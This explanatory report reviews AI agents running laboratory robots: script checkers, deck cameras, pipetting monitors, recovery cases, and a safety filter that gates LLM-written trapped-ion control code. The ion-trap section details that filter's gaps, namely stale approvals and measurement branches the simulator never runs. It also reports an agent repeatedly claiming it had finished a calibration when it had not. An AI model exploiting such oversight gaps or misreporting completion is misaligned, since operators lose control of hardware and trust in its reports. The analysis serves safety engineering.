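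Setty and colleagues tested the checker on 24 scripts. They planted one error in each of 13 and took the other 11, which were supposed to be correct, from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library. The checker flagged two official tutorials on serial dilution for reusing tips, and the researchers agreed that this was a real error. They relabelled both as faulty, which left 15 faulty scripts and nine correct ones, and called the score based on the new labels the adjusted F1.

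| Checker | Faulty scripts caught, of 15 | Correct scripts flagged, of 9 | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or Nemotron-3 Ultra | 15 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4 without the rules | 15 | 3 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o without the rules | 15 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Rules alone, applied by text matching | 10 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Flagging every script | 15 | 9 | 0.77 |

The last row is a calculation for comparison, and the two false alarms for rules alone follow from the published score. Because 15 of the 24 scripts were faulty, a checker that rejected everything would score 0.77. GPT-4o without the rules did little better, scoring 0.79 and approving only one of the nine correct scripts. Rules alone scored lower than rejecting everything would, but they would be more useful because they approved seven of the nine.

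Every model caught all 13 planted errors with or without the rules. The rules reduced false alarms, presumably because they defined what counted as an error. They also made the choice of model less important. Nemotron, which anyone can download, matched the best commercial models. It took about 57 seconds per script on a free service, compared with about 6 seconds for GPT-4o, but that delay is acceptable before a run that lasts hours.

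Setty and colleagues regard the remaining false alarms as harmless because the checker errs on the side of caution. That is true if a person reads each warning and decides what to do. But an agent that automatically rewrites any script that triggers a warning could introduce an error into a correct one, and a person who gets too many false alarms may start ignoring warnings.

Some warnings also concern choices the researcher made deliberately. AEGIS would probably flag the fluorescein protocol for reusing tips in its dilution, even if the researcher had decided to accept the carry-over.

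The test's main limit is that it covers only known rules. Setty and colleagues call it a "rule-coverage benchmark" and don't claim that AEGIS can detect kinds of error they didn't anticipate. The same team wrote the rules and planted the errors, and each faulty script broke a single rule, so the 13 planted errors can cover at most 13 of the 22 rules. In a separate test on three scripts with several errors each, AEGIS found all eight errors. The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for the main score runs from about 0.88 to 1.00. An F1 of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean AEGIS would catch 97 percent of the mistakes agents make in a working laboratory.

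Models do worse in tests that give them less help. *LabCompiler* tested them on 2,000 written protocols, each with one planted defect, such as a missing step, an incompatible reagent or a vague instruction. Claude Opus 5, the best single model on average, named the right kind of defect about 65 percent of the time, and its repairs scored about 45 out of 100. Models found vague instructions especially hard to identify. LabCompiler's full system, which can consult notes from earlier repairs, reached about 78 percent on identification and 54 out of 100 on repairs.

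The same system scored 77 percent for identifying the defect and 55.5 percent for repairing it on 259 protocols containing mistakes that student teams had made in the iGEM synthetic biology competition. Naming and repairing a defect in prose is harder than flagging a faulty script, so these results aren't directly comparable with those of AEGIS. But they suggest that a laboratory should add a rule whenever it discovers a new kind of mistake, instead of expecting the model to detect it next time.

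### Comparing the deck with the protocol

All of these checks assume that the bench matches the script. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test that assumption on an Opentrons Flex. A webcam costing about $60 photographs the deck from outside the robot. Software divides the picture into 14 regions, identifies the plate, rack or other item in each, and compares the arrangement with a library of protocols. It then marks items that are missing, in the wrong slot or not part of the protocol. Results took about two seconds on a laptop and about four through a cloud server.

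In 29 pictures of a correctly loaded deck, the software identified 95.1 percent of the items that had to match exactly. In 15 of the 17 mistakes, it confused one metal block with a similar one. Since that block was in every picture, more than half of the pictures produced a false alarm. The system can't prevent the run from starting, so the operator has to notice a warning and judge whether it is real.

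These results give little evidence of how often the system would catch a real mistake, because Qiu and colleagues measured agreement with the expected layout mostly on decks that people had set up correctly. They propose recording real set-up mistakes. The software also chooses the protocol that best fits the picture. If someone sets up the deck correctly for the wrong experiment, every slot could appear correct, and the operator could notice the mistake only by reading the protocol's name. An agent's script already specifies which item belongs in each slot, so comparing the picture with the script would avoid this problem. Qiu and colleagues plan to generate the expected layouts from protocol files.

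A rotated plate is harder to detect. Tecan's DeckCheck system compares a photograph of the deck with a stored one, but Tecan warns in the manual that the system can't detect a plate turned by 180 degrees, a different type of tip, the shape of the wells or some missing tubes. The Flex system probably can't detect a rotated plate either, because its developers trained it on flipped and rotated pictures to recognise items in any orientation.

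The camera can't measure the volume in a reservoir or detect a single missing tip or tube. Weighing a reservoir or scanning a barcode could reveal some of what the camera misses, but a barcode shows only which liquid somebody recorded for that container.

### Authorising each command in a trapped-ion experiment

Some laboratories want an agent to write new control code without being able to damage the apparatus. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (June 2026), Wang, Qi and colleagues at Duke University and the University of Maryland describe a system that separates permission to write code from permission to run it. They used it on a trapped-ion experiment, in which electric fields hold charged particles in a vacuum while lasers cool and control them. ARTIQ is the software that times the laser pulses and other signals.

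The agent can reach the hardware only through a program called the safety filter. When the agent submits a script, the filter first checks it for forbidden code, such as a command that would run other programs on the control computer. It then runs the script in a simulator, which lists every operation the script would perform. Finally, the filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with the limits the operator has set for that device.

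If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token that authorises the call. If a value exceeds a limit, the filter blocks the script. If the script uses a device or command without a configured limit, or the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person, who can add a limit or approve that particular call.

Each automatic token works once, for one call with exactly the contents that were approved. If the agent gets approval for a script that sets a laser to 20 percent power and then edits the script to set it to 90, the approval no longer matches and the new version has to go through the filter again. Without this condition, the agent could get approval for a harmless script and then run a different one.

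The filter also stores approved scripts so that it doesn't have to simulate identical copies again. If an operator tightens a limit, old approvals remain valid, so a script that breaks the new limit can still pass until somebody removes its approval. Wang and colleagues make the operator responsible for removing old approvals.

Some equipment needs stricter controls. A person has to authorise the use of instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. Wang and colleagues also tested the filter by attacking it and found gaps.

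### What the agent built at Duke

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked with a calcium ion and a calcium-containing molecular ion held side by side. The lasers acted on the calcium ion, and the molecular ion cooled through the motion the two ions shared. For each of five stages, an operator gave the agent a short request and any equipment details it needed, such as the directions and powers of the laser beams. The agent wrote the code, ran it through the filter and revised it based on the results.

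| Stage | Purpose | Operator's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with laser light | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the laser frequency that the calcium ion absorbs | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining vibration | Collect more data, use a stricter test of the fit, shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find the pulse length that switches the ion between two states | None |
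| Ramsey measurement | Find how long a combination of the two states survives | None |

After cooling, the two measured vibrations had average energies of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta above their minimum. A quantum is the smallest step by which a vibration's energy can change. The agent's original cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator asked for a faster one, the agent rewrote the sequence to apply two lasers together instead of alternately, which cut the time to 19 milliseconds with similar results. These measurements are stronger evidence than a score for code because they show that the ions responded as they should.

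The agent needed much more guidance with its next task, cancelling the magnetic field that the 60 Hz mains supply produced at the ions. It had to use the ions to measure this field, calculate an opposing signal and send it to a coil through a separate waveform generator.

The agent started by adjusting the strength and timing of the whole signal. This helped, but the improvement levelled off because the coil and its amplifier shifted each frequency by a different amount. The agent kept refining the two settings and repeatedly reported that it had finished. An operator had to redirect it to correct each frequency separately. The operator also chose a better measure of success and pointed out that the agent was fitting the wrong kind of curve to its data.

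Without correction, the ion's signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. With the agent's correction, it lasted about 1,480 microseconds. Timing each measurement to the mains cycle, without cancelling the field, gave about 1,500 microseconds. Since the two independent methods gave similar values, the correction probably removed nearly all of the mains disturbance.

Wang and colleagues later put four of the problems to the same model as separate questions, and it answered all four correctly. They conclude that the model knew enough to solve them but became stuck in its original approach as the conversation grew. That is plausible, but whoever wrote the separate questions had already worked out what to ask, which gave the model part of the answer. The evidence also comes from a single campaign. The team now plans to have a separate agent look for stalled work and redefine the problem,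 which would show whether a fresh conversation is enough.

The Maryland test was more limited because, according to Wang and colleagues, the system used the real control hardware but had no signal from trapped ions. The test therefore showed that the software could send and check commands on a second apparatus, but did not show that the agent could calibrate it. However, QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, describes a deployment on live experiments at both sites.

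### Branches that the simulation never runs

A simulator has to supply a result whenever a script takes a measurement. At Duke, the simulated light detector always returns zero photons, as if the ion were dark. Consider this invented script, on a laser with a power limit of 0.5:

```
photons = count_photons()
if photons > 5:
    set_laser_power(0.9)
else:
    set_laser_power(0.2)
```

In the simulation, the count is zero, so the script sets the power to 0.2 and stays within the limit. On the real apparatus, a bright ion would make the script take the other branch, which the simulation never ran, and set the power to 0.9.

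Running both branches would solve the problem here, but the number of paths grows quickly. Ten measurements with two possible results each can give 1,024 paths, and 20 can give more than a million. A script that repeats a step until the ion turns bright may have no fixed number of paths. The filter rejects scripts that visibly branch on a measurement, but it can miss a branch if the code passes the result through other variables first.

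This restriction did not prevent the Duke calibrations, because each script followed a fixed sequence. The agent chose what to do next after seeing the results, and each new script went through the filter. This works when a decision can wait for the agent, but not when the apparatus has to react to a measurement within nanoseconds, a case Wang and colleagues leave for future work. An interlock that checks each value as the device receives it would apply to every branch, if it were fast enough.

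Liquid handlers have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Flex's check for liquid in a well always returns yes in a simulated run. If a script has instructions for an empty well, the simulator never tests them, and they first run when a real well is empty. A developer could run the simulation once with each answer, which is practical when a script has only a few such checks.

### Safe commands and pointless experiments

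Even a filter that checked every branch would approve a useless experiment. A script could fire a laser at a frequency that the ion doesn't absorb, for a permitted time and at a permitted power, and collect a thousand measurements that show no effect. The Duke simulator has no model of how light affects an ion, so running the script in it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues chose this narrow scope deliberately. Anyone can check afterwards whether a voltage stayed within its limit, whereas deciding whether an experiment makes sense often takes judgement. They expect the agent to notice from the results that a measurement was pointless and try something else. That should work when the data are obviously empty, but it is less dependable when the results look reasonable. During the magnetic-field work, the agent accepted an unsuitable curve and stopped too early, although every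 command it sent was permitted.

Relying on the agent to notice a pointless experiment is reasonable for an ion trap, where running one wastes little except time. If the sample is irreplaceable, the experiment's design has to be checked by a person or against a written rule before the robot opens the tube.

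## Detecting a failure during a run and recovering from it

No pre-run check can reveal that a tip will draw in a bubble or that somebody will leave a rack in the centrifuge. An agent can respond to such a failure only if a sensor detects it during the run. The agent then has to decide what to do with a sample that the failure may already have changed.

### Sensors inside the pipette

Expensive liquid handlers detect many bad transfers by measuring the pressure of the air between the plunger and the liquid in the pipetting channel. When the plunger rises, this pressure falls and liquid flows into the tip. If something blocks the tip, no liquid can enter and the pressure falls further than usual. If the tip is above the liquid, air enters easily and the pressure hardly changes. Hamilton's tolerance band for the pressure curve depends on the liquid, because a viscous liquid resists the flow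 and normally produces a larger drop than water does.

Other sensors find the liquid's surface before the transfer begins. Tecan's machines combine a capacitive method with a pressure-based one, according to Setty and colleagues. In the capacitive method, a conductive tip acts as an electrode, and its capacitance changes when it touches the liquid. The pressure method detects when the liquid's surface closes the end of the tip. Foam can cause errors in both methods because the tip touches it before reaching the liquid.

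The OT-2 has none of these sensors, so a laboratory has to monitor it with external equipment. Earlier camera systems for the OT-2 could each detect only a few signs of failure. One estimated the volume of liquid in the tip but could not detect air bubbles, and another detected only droplets left on the tip.

### How AEGIS watches a transfer

The camera monitor in AEGIS, the Argonne system that also checks scripts against written rules, uses four pictures to check a whole liquid transfer. An ordinary webcam photographs the deck once a second, against black cardboard that makes the tip stand out. The software gets each command's finish time from the robot and uses these times to select pictures of the tip after it draws up liquid, on the way to the well, as it dispenses, and after it lifts away.

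A small detector then finds the tip in each of the four pictures. Software crops each picture to that region and shrinks it to a greyscale image of 48 × 48 pixels, so the four crops combined give a list of 9,216 numbers.

Setty and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 26 normal transfers, using a method called principal component analysis. It finds the average of the examples and the patterns in which they differ most from it. The researchers kept 15 patterns, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the variation. For a new transfer *x*, the software combines the average and the patterns to get as close to *x* as it can. If the closest match is *x̂*, the transfer's score is

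‖*x* − *x̂*‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all 9,216 pixels. A normal transfer should have a low score. A transfer that leaves a column of dye in the tip should have a higher one, because no combination of the normal patterns reproduces that column.

The model needs no examples of failures, which helps laboratories that have recorded few. With 25 patterns, however, the software could reproduce all 26 examples exactly, so their scores would drop to almost zero and nearly any new transfer would look abnormal. With so few examples, neural networks learned to copy any input, so they reproduced failures as accurately as normal transfers.

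Lighting and camera settings also affect the scores, which roughly doubled between two sessions on the same equipment. AEGIS therefore recalibrates on the first six wells of every run. It calculates their median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the six scores from that median. Any later well whose score is within 0.7 MAD of the median passes without further checks.

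AEGIS sends pictures of the other wells, along with the colour of the liquid, to a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7. It prompts the model for a sceptical, a routine and an expert assessment of the four pictures, and pauses the robot if the model reports a failure in any of the three assessments. The statistical model can't pause the robot by itself, because an unusual well may still be good.

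The calibration depends on the first six wells being filled correctly. If a pipette delivered 95 µL instead of 100 µL from the start of the run, AEGIS would treat the short transfers as normal.

### What the camera catches

Setty and colleagues tested the statistical model without the vision-language model on 36 planted failures and 26 normal transfers with a 1,000 µL pipette. They held out one plate at a time, fitted the model to normal transfers from the other plates, and set the alarm threshold using the held-out plate's first normal well. This is reasonably close to how the monitor would be used on a new plate.

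The average precision was 0.89. It measures how well the scores rank failures above normal wells across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.58 here because 58 percent of the transfers were failures.

At the threshold the researchers used, the F1 score was 0.71. The model caught 23 of the 36 failures and falsely flagged six of the ten remaining normal wells. Flagging all 46 wells would have given an F1 of 0.88. The ranking contains useful information, but setting the threshold from a single well on a new plate loses much of it.

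Large errors were easier to catch. The model flagged all three transfers that delivered a quarter of the liquid, but only one of the three that delivered three quarters. It caught five of six transfers that dispensed nothing and one of six with an air bubble. A bubble less than a millimetre across barely shows in a webcam picture, and some of the planted bubbles may have been too small to see.

With a 20 µL pipette, whose smaller tip covers far fewer pixels, F1 fell to 0.47 and the model detected only 31 percent of the failures. More training examples did not improve the result, so a sharper or closer camera would probably help more. This weakness matters because small transfers tend to have larger percentage errors.

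The researchers then ran the full monitor on a real OT-2, with one planted failure per run and five runs for each condition:

| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught in normal use | Caught when every well goes to the vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
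| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

Having the vision-language model check every well helped when dye remained visible in the tip, but not when the pipette had drawn up nothing, because the tip is also empty after a successful dispense. Only the earlier picture, taken as the tip moved to the well, shows the difference, and the model tended to rely on the last picture.

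Clear water in a clear tip has very little contrast when viewed from the side. The monitor caught only one water failure, which it reported with low confidence and the wrong description. Setty and colleagues infer that the tip's appearance does contain some information about failures, because the statistical model had flagged eight of 12 water failures in the earlier test. But the same model flagged 60 percent of normal wells, so eight of 12 is weak evidence. The limitation affects much ordinary lab work, since most buffers and many DNA solutions are as clear as water. The researchers propose photographing the plate from above after the run to measure the volume in each well, which would not depend on seeing liquid inside the tip.

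The robot took 13.3 seconds on average to halt. AEGIS spent about four of those seconds waiting for pictures and 5.5 on the vision-language model, and the robot then had to finish its current step. In the demonstration, that step ended with the robot discarding the tip, so it halted before the next well. If a script uses the same tip for several wells, the pipette may reach the next well before AEGIS sends the pause.

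### False alarms on a full plate

Failures outnumbered normal wells by 36 to 10 in the test, but most wells on a working plate are fine. Suppose that two wells fail on a 96-well plate and that the statistical model performs as it did in the test:

| | Wells | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 23 of 36 | 1.3 |
| Normal | 94 | 6 of 10 | 56.4 |

Only about one alarm in 45 (2 percent) would be real, compared with 79 percent in the test, entirely because failures were more common in the test. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on ten wells. Its 95 percent interval is about 31 to 83 percent, or 29 to 78 false alarms on this plate.

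These alarms don't stop the robot directly, because the vision-language model reviews them first. The model would have to dismiss about 55 of the 56 to leave only one false pause per plate, and it might do so. Setty and colleagues attribute only one false pause in the live demonstration to the model, on a normal well of water. But they report false pauses as a count rather than a rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how many to expect over a whole plate.

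The cost also depends on how many wells need review. Each review costs about 11 cents, so Setty and colleagues estimate $1.63 per plate in normal use, when 15.7 percent of wells go to the vision-language model, and $10.33 when all of them do. The lower estimate looks optimistic. By the definition of the MAD, at least half of the six calibration wells lie one MAD or more from the median. If later wells vary in the same way, a band of 0.7 MAD will exclude at least half of the good ones, and the cost will be closer to $5, which is still small for protecting a plate of scarce samples.

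False alarms do much more harm if an agent acts on them without review. An agent that repeated the dispense in every well flagged by the statistical model would add a second dose to about 56 correctly filled wells to reach one or two that had failed. If the agent pauses for review instead, a false alarm delays the run, but a person can usually dismiss it without touching the sample.

### Learning from simulated failures

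Robotic arms fail in more varied ways than pipettes, and staging thousands of real failures with glassware would be slow and dangerous. The developers of *LabRobFail* (July 2026) therefore created failures in a simulated chemistry laboratory. They started with successful recordings of tasks such as pouring from a flask or opening a drying oven, then made the tasks fail in three ways:

- **Control.** They added random errors to the arm's position and angle, or made the gripper ignore a command.
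- **Physics.** They changed properties such as friction, mass and viscosity, so that a grip that normally holds a beaker might let it slip.
- **Plan.** They skipped steps, reversed their order, or substituted the wrong object.

The result was more than 20,000 recordings of over 70 tasks, with successful and failed attempts paired under identical conditions. The failures fall into five categories:

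| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception | The gripper closes beside an object because the arm has misjudged its position |
| Grasping | A beaker slips out of a weak grip |
| Motion | The arm stops just before it presses a button |
| Logic | The arm makes a stirring movement before it has picked up the glass rod |
| Safety | The arm does not return a flask to its proper place |

For each recording, a model receives a grid of pictures from several cameras. It must list the actions in order, decide whether anything went wrong, give the frame where the failure began, rate its severity, name its category and propose a correction. The developers trained a specialised model for this task, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model.

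| Question | Specialised model, familiar settings | GPT-5.4, familiar settings | Specialised model, new objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in order | 94.45% | 45.16% | 89.09% |
| Did anything fail? | 90.83% | 52.34% | 71.02% |
| At which frame? | 77.21% | 15.88% | 41.41% |
| How severe? | 83.18% | 47.06% | 46.02% |
| Which category? | 73.21% | 38.54% | 48.72% |
| How to correct it? (overlap with the reference wording, from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

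Whether anything failed is a yes-or-no question, so GPT-5.4's 52.34 percent is close to guessing. But the comparison gives the specialised model a large advantage, because it had trained on four fifths of the recordings, with the same simulated rooms, cameras and kinds of failure as in the test. The developers split the recordings at random, so one member of a matched pair could easily be in the training set and the other in the test set.

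The specialised model also learned the benchmark's conventions during training, and some of these are hard to guess. For example, a glass rod that enters a beaker at the wrong angle counts as a safety failure, while an arm that twists as it puts down a beaker counts as a motion failure. The reference corrections also follow fixed templates, so a general model could suggest a sensible correction in different words and receive almost no credit.

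The specialised model's results in unseen environments are a better measure of what it learned. It detected failures with 79.15 percent accuracy with new objects, 85.56 percent in new scenes, and 71.02 percent with both. The developers did not report GPT-5.4's results in these settings, but they did test the original Qwen model. Training raised Qwen's accuracy by 31 percentage points on familiar material, but by only eight points when both the objects and the scenes were new, from 62.83 to 71.02 percent.

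A real laboratory would differ from the training data at least as much as the new objects and scenes did, because those also came from the simulator. The developers acknowledge that training without real images leaves a visual gap. The benchmark also covers only what an arm does to objects, so a model that performs well on it could recognise a dropped beaker but miss a well that contains 60 µL instead of 100 µL.

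### Does a better diagnosis help the robot recover?

*LabRobFail* next used the specialised model to supervise two robot policies, OpenVLA and ACT. The model monitored the task and generated corrections such as "open the gripper" or "move the arm forward", which were converted into movements using a fixed dictionary.

With the supervisor, success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points in all eight combinations of task and policy. The largest gain was in pouring with ACT, from 32 to 48 percent, and one of the smallest was in placing an object with OpenVLA, from 48 to 52 percent. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so a gain of four points is one extra success. Assuming the unsupervised policies also had 25 attempts per task, total successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200, or from 41 to 50 percent. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single gain, because all eight rates would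 be unlikely to improve if the supervisor made no difference.

A robot that fails half the time isn't ready to handle samples without supervision. Even when an error is recognised, the arm may lack the skill to correct it. Pouring with OpenVLA succeeded in only seven of 25 attempts, even with the supervisor's help. For a fallen object or another critical failure, the model's list of corrections includes asking someone to fix the problem by hand.

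### Five responses to a failure

An agent that detects a failure can retry the action, try it with a different well or sample, repair the cause, stop the run, or ask a person. Each response depends on different assumptions about what went wrong.

| Response | When it suits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The first attempt changed nothing, and the cause was momentary | A tip did not attach to the pipette | A second dose, or a worse fault |
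| Retry elsewhere | The problem is confined to one well or tip, and there is spare sample | Foam in a well | The new sample has a different history |
| Repair | The agent knows the cause and has a way to remove it | A rack is in the wrong place | The repair changes the sample |
| Stop | Continuing would do more damage than waiting | A pipette keeps delivering too little | Reactions and evaporation continue |
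| Ask a person | The problem needs hands, eyes or knowledge that the system lacks | A reservoir has tipped over | Nobody is there to answer |

After detecting a failure, it is often sensible for an agent to stop the run while it asks a person what to do, but only if the delay won't damage the sample. Otherwise, the agent may need to finish the current step or cool the plate before stopping.

The equipment also limits which recoveries are possible. Setty and colleagues distinguish failures that new commands could fix from those that need physical help. An OT-2 can change a tip or draw from a fresh reservoir, but it can't refill an empty tip rack or clean up a spill. AEGIS currently leaves recovery to people. It pauses the robot and sends the operator the well's position, the suspected failure and the saved pictures.

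### Genentech's protein assay

Genentech, a biotechnology company, tried an agent on the BCA assay, a standard protein measurement. The sample changes colour according to how much protein it contains, and a plate reader measures the change. Claude controlled a liquid handler, a robotic arm and the plate reader through the Model Hardware Standard.

According to noze, Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common laboratory reference protein. It tried different speeds and compared each result with an expert's transfer on the same plate. The expert's transfer gave Claude a physical reference that didn't depend on its own command log.

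Claude settled on about 140 µL per second for water and 10 µL per second for the protein solution. Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable for the equipment. The lower rate for the protein solution also fits the trade magazine Lab Manager's advice to use a lower flow rate for viscous liquids to prevent air bubbles.

Even at the best speed the agent could find, the protein transfers were much less accurate than the water transfers. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large differences from the expert's transfer, was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for protein. If both figures use the same scale, the error for protein was about 11 times as large.

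During this work, Claude recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid. Then the protein solution began to form bubbles, which reduce the volume that enters the tip, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and scatter light in the plate reader. Claude received an error, mistook it for a software problem, and retried in the same well with different settings.

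Retrying had been a good response to a missed tip because the pipette had not yet touched the sample. Here, however, each retry stirred the solution and produced more bubbles, which made the next error more likely.

Repeated mixing in one well can also introduce air if the mixing volume isn't updated as liquid is removed. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* warn that the company's software calculates the mixing volume from the amount originally in the well. If a well starts with 100 µL and the software mixes 80 µL at a time, removing 40 µL leaves only 60 µL, so the next mixing stroke pulls in air. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this happened at Genentech, but an agent that retries in a partly used well should first recalculate the mixing volume.

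The researchers told Claude that bubbles were causing the error and that it should move to a clean well and mix fewer times. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson later became part of a set of reusable written instructions ("skills") for handling liquids. Moving to a clean well requires spare sample, which Genentech had for a common reference protein but might not have for a patient's protein.

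noze concludes that Claude did not know the physics of the failure. It is also possible that Claude knew that protein solutions foam but didn't connect this with the error message. In the Duke ion-trap experiment, a Claude model got stuck on problems that it later solved as separate questions. Genentech could distinguish these explanations by asking the same model, in a new conversation, what might cause a liquid-detection error in a viscous protein solution. If it named bubbles, a prompt to consider physical causes before every retry might be enough. If it didn't, the laboratory would have to supply the knowledge for each kind of failure, and a skill about foam would not help with, say, a precipitate that blocks the tip.

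Anthropic treats the case as evidence that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. A camera over the plate would also have helped, because the error message did not indicate foam in the well.

### Automata's missing rack

A misplaced object is easier to deal with because a camera can show both the problem and the result of the repair. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, demonstrated this with a robotic arm sent to collect a rack of tubes that was not in its expected place. Most scheduling software would have stopped and waited for an operator.

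Automata's LINQ software called on Claude, which used cameras on the bench to confirm that the rack was missing. The rack was in the centrifuge. Claude proposed having the arm move it to the scanner and repeating the failed scan. LINQ assessed the proposal, replanned the run and carried it out. It then checked the camera again before clearing the error and continuing.

The final check is important because the arm could have reported a successful movement without holding the rack. Claude only proposed the repair. LINQ still had to fit the new movements into the schedule, since another machine might have needed the arm or the scanner.

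Automata reports that misplaced plates, racks and similar items cause roughly 80 percent of the errors involving its robotic arm. This suggests one fairly simple kind of repair could prevent many stoppages. But the figure excludes errors that don't involve the arm, such as a pipette delivering too little liquid without raising an error. Automata sells the system and describes only one successful example, without saying how often the repair fails or how often Claude misidentifies a rack.

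Putting a rack back also doesn't reverse any damage to the samples while it was in the wrong place. If the tubes should have been at 4 °C, an hour in a warm centrifuge could have spoiled them, even though the picture now looks right. The record should therefore include how long the rack was missing, and the run should continue only if that time is within the sample's limit.

The arm cannot fix some problems. Automata mentions a liquid handler with the wrong items on its deck and a room too hot for an incubator to hold its temperature. In those cases, the agent can identify the cause and tell the operator, who has to fix it.

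### Tetsuwan's bubbles

While Tetsuwan Scientific, the company behind the pipetting campaign, was preparing a qPCR test for pollution in San Pedro Creek in California, a camera detected bubbles in the PCR master mix. Tetsuwan's system searched the laboratory's connected devices for one that could remove the bubbles, and proposed a gentle spin in a centrifuge rather than repeating the transfer. Spinning forces the liquid to the bottom and lets the air escape, which removes the bubbles without using up more sample.

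Published accounts differ about who moved the sample. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports Anthropic's version, in which the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent commands to it. Tetsuwan's account adds that the centrifuge was away from the robot's deck, and that the system sealed the plate and asked a person over Slack to carry it to the centrifuge, then to carry it back after the spin.

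Both versions can be accurate, but they give different impressions of how well the system would work at night. The agent chose the repair, which is the harder intellectual step and the one that went wrong at Genentech, but it needed somebody in the building to finish the job. A laboratory that counted this as an automatic recovery would underestimate the staff it needed.

Asking for help was still a good decision. The plate was sealed during the wait, and the request was specific enough that the operator didn't have to diagnose the problem, as they would have with a message that read only "bubble error".

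Tetsuwan and Genentech had different equipment, samples and software, so the contrast doesn't show that one agent reasons better than the other. Tetsuwan's camera identified the bubbles, whereas Claude at Genentech had to infer them from an error. An agent can find the right response much more easily when the system reports the physical condition.

### When a retry is safe

An agent should retry without asking only if all four of these conditions hold:

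1. **It knows what the failed attempt did to the sample.** Either nothing changed, or a measurement shows how much did and the agent corrects for it.
2. **It has a reason to expect a different result.** The cause was momentary, or the agent has removed it, and another attempt won't make the fault worse.
3. **The experiment can afford another attempt.** There is enough sample and time, and the result will still be comparable with the others.
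4. **Something other than the command log can confirm success.** A balance or camera can do this, and QuEra's laser controller compares the laser with an absolute wavelength.

A failed tip pickup usually meets all four conditions. The pipette hasn't touched the liquid, the rack holds other tips, and a camera can show whether the next one is attached. Foam in a protein sample fails the second condition if the agent stays in the same well.

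A partial dispense doesn't meet the first condition unless the agent can measure it. If a balance shows that only 60 µL of 100 µL arrived, the agent can add the missing 40 µL, as long as the reaction can tolerate the delay.

The agent also needs a limit on retries, because each failure makes a lasting cause more likely. Suppose that 80 percent of missed tips have a momentary cause, which a retry fixes nine times out of ten, and the other 20 percent have a lasting cause that no retry can fix. If the first retry fails, the probability of a lasting cause rises from 20 to 71 percent:

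0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.71.

After a second failed retry it is about 96 percent. With these numbers, a third attempt would almost certainly waste another tip, so the agent should stop and send the operator its pictures and a list of what it has tried.

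## Deciding what the agent may do alone

Before a laboratory leaves an agent alone with its instruments, it has to decide whether the agent should act during the run or write a fixed program beforehand that runs without it. It also has to decide which choices the agent may make without asking a person. These decisions are separate, because an agent that acts during a run may have a great deal of freedom or almost none. Three projects that used the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), Anthropic's common driver for instruments, made these decisions differently.

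### Why a laser can look locked in the wrong mode

QuEra builds quantum computers from individual atoms, which it controls with lasers. The atoms respond only to light at a precise frequency, so feedback circuits constantly correct the laser for changes in temperature, pressure and vibration. Physicists call a laser held at the right frequency "locked". If the lock breaks, the computer stops. In the past, an expert sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night to restore the lock, according to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026).

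The titanium–sapphire laser in QuEra's project can run at many separate frequencies, called modes. Two filters inside it select a mode. One makes large jumps in frequency, and the other makes smaller jumps. A third control, the piezo, adjusts the frequency smoothly and quickly but only over a short range.

After a small disturbance, the piezo brings the laser back to its target. A large disturbance can push the laser into a neighbouring mode, where the feedback then holds it stable. The feedback relies on a signal from an optical cavity, a pair of mirrors that resonates at many regularly spaced frequencies, so the signal can look normal even when the laser is at the wrong frequency. Returning the coarse filter to its old position doesn't help, because the laser tends to stay in its current mode. The expert has to move the filter well past that position until the laser jumps back, then quickly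 back it off so that the laser settles in the right mode.

A program that checked only the cavity signal would report a successful recovery even if the laser were in the wrong mode, and the computer would resume work with light that its atoms don't respond to properly. QuEra therefore required a second measurement, of the laser's absolute wavelength, before the program could report success.

### Developing a recovery program on live hardware

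Four QuEra specialists had already written a recovery script by hand, but it could handle only the failures they had thought of. QuEra says this took two to three weeks. The account that accompanied Anthropic's announcement says several months, but QuEra is better placed to know. The script worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze, which cites the same account.

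QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a testbed with about $700,000 of equipment. Four fresh instances of the model worked in a cycle. The first proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, and the second wrote it into the script. The third ran the script on the real laser and logged each step, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded in 96 percent of the development trials.

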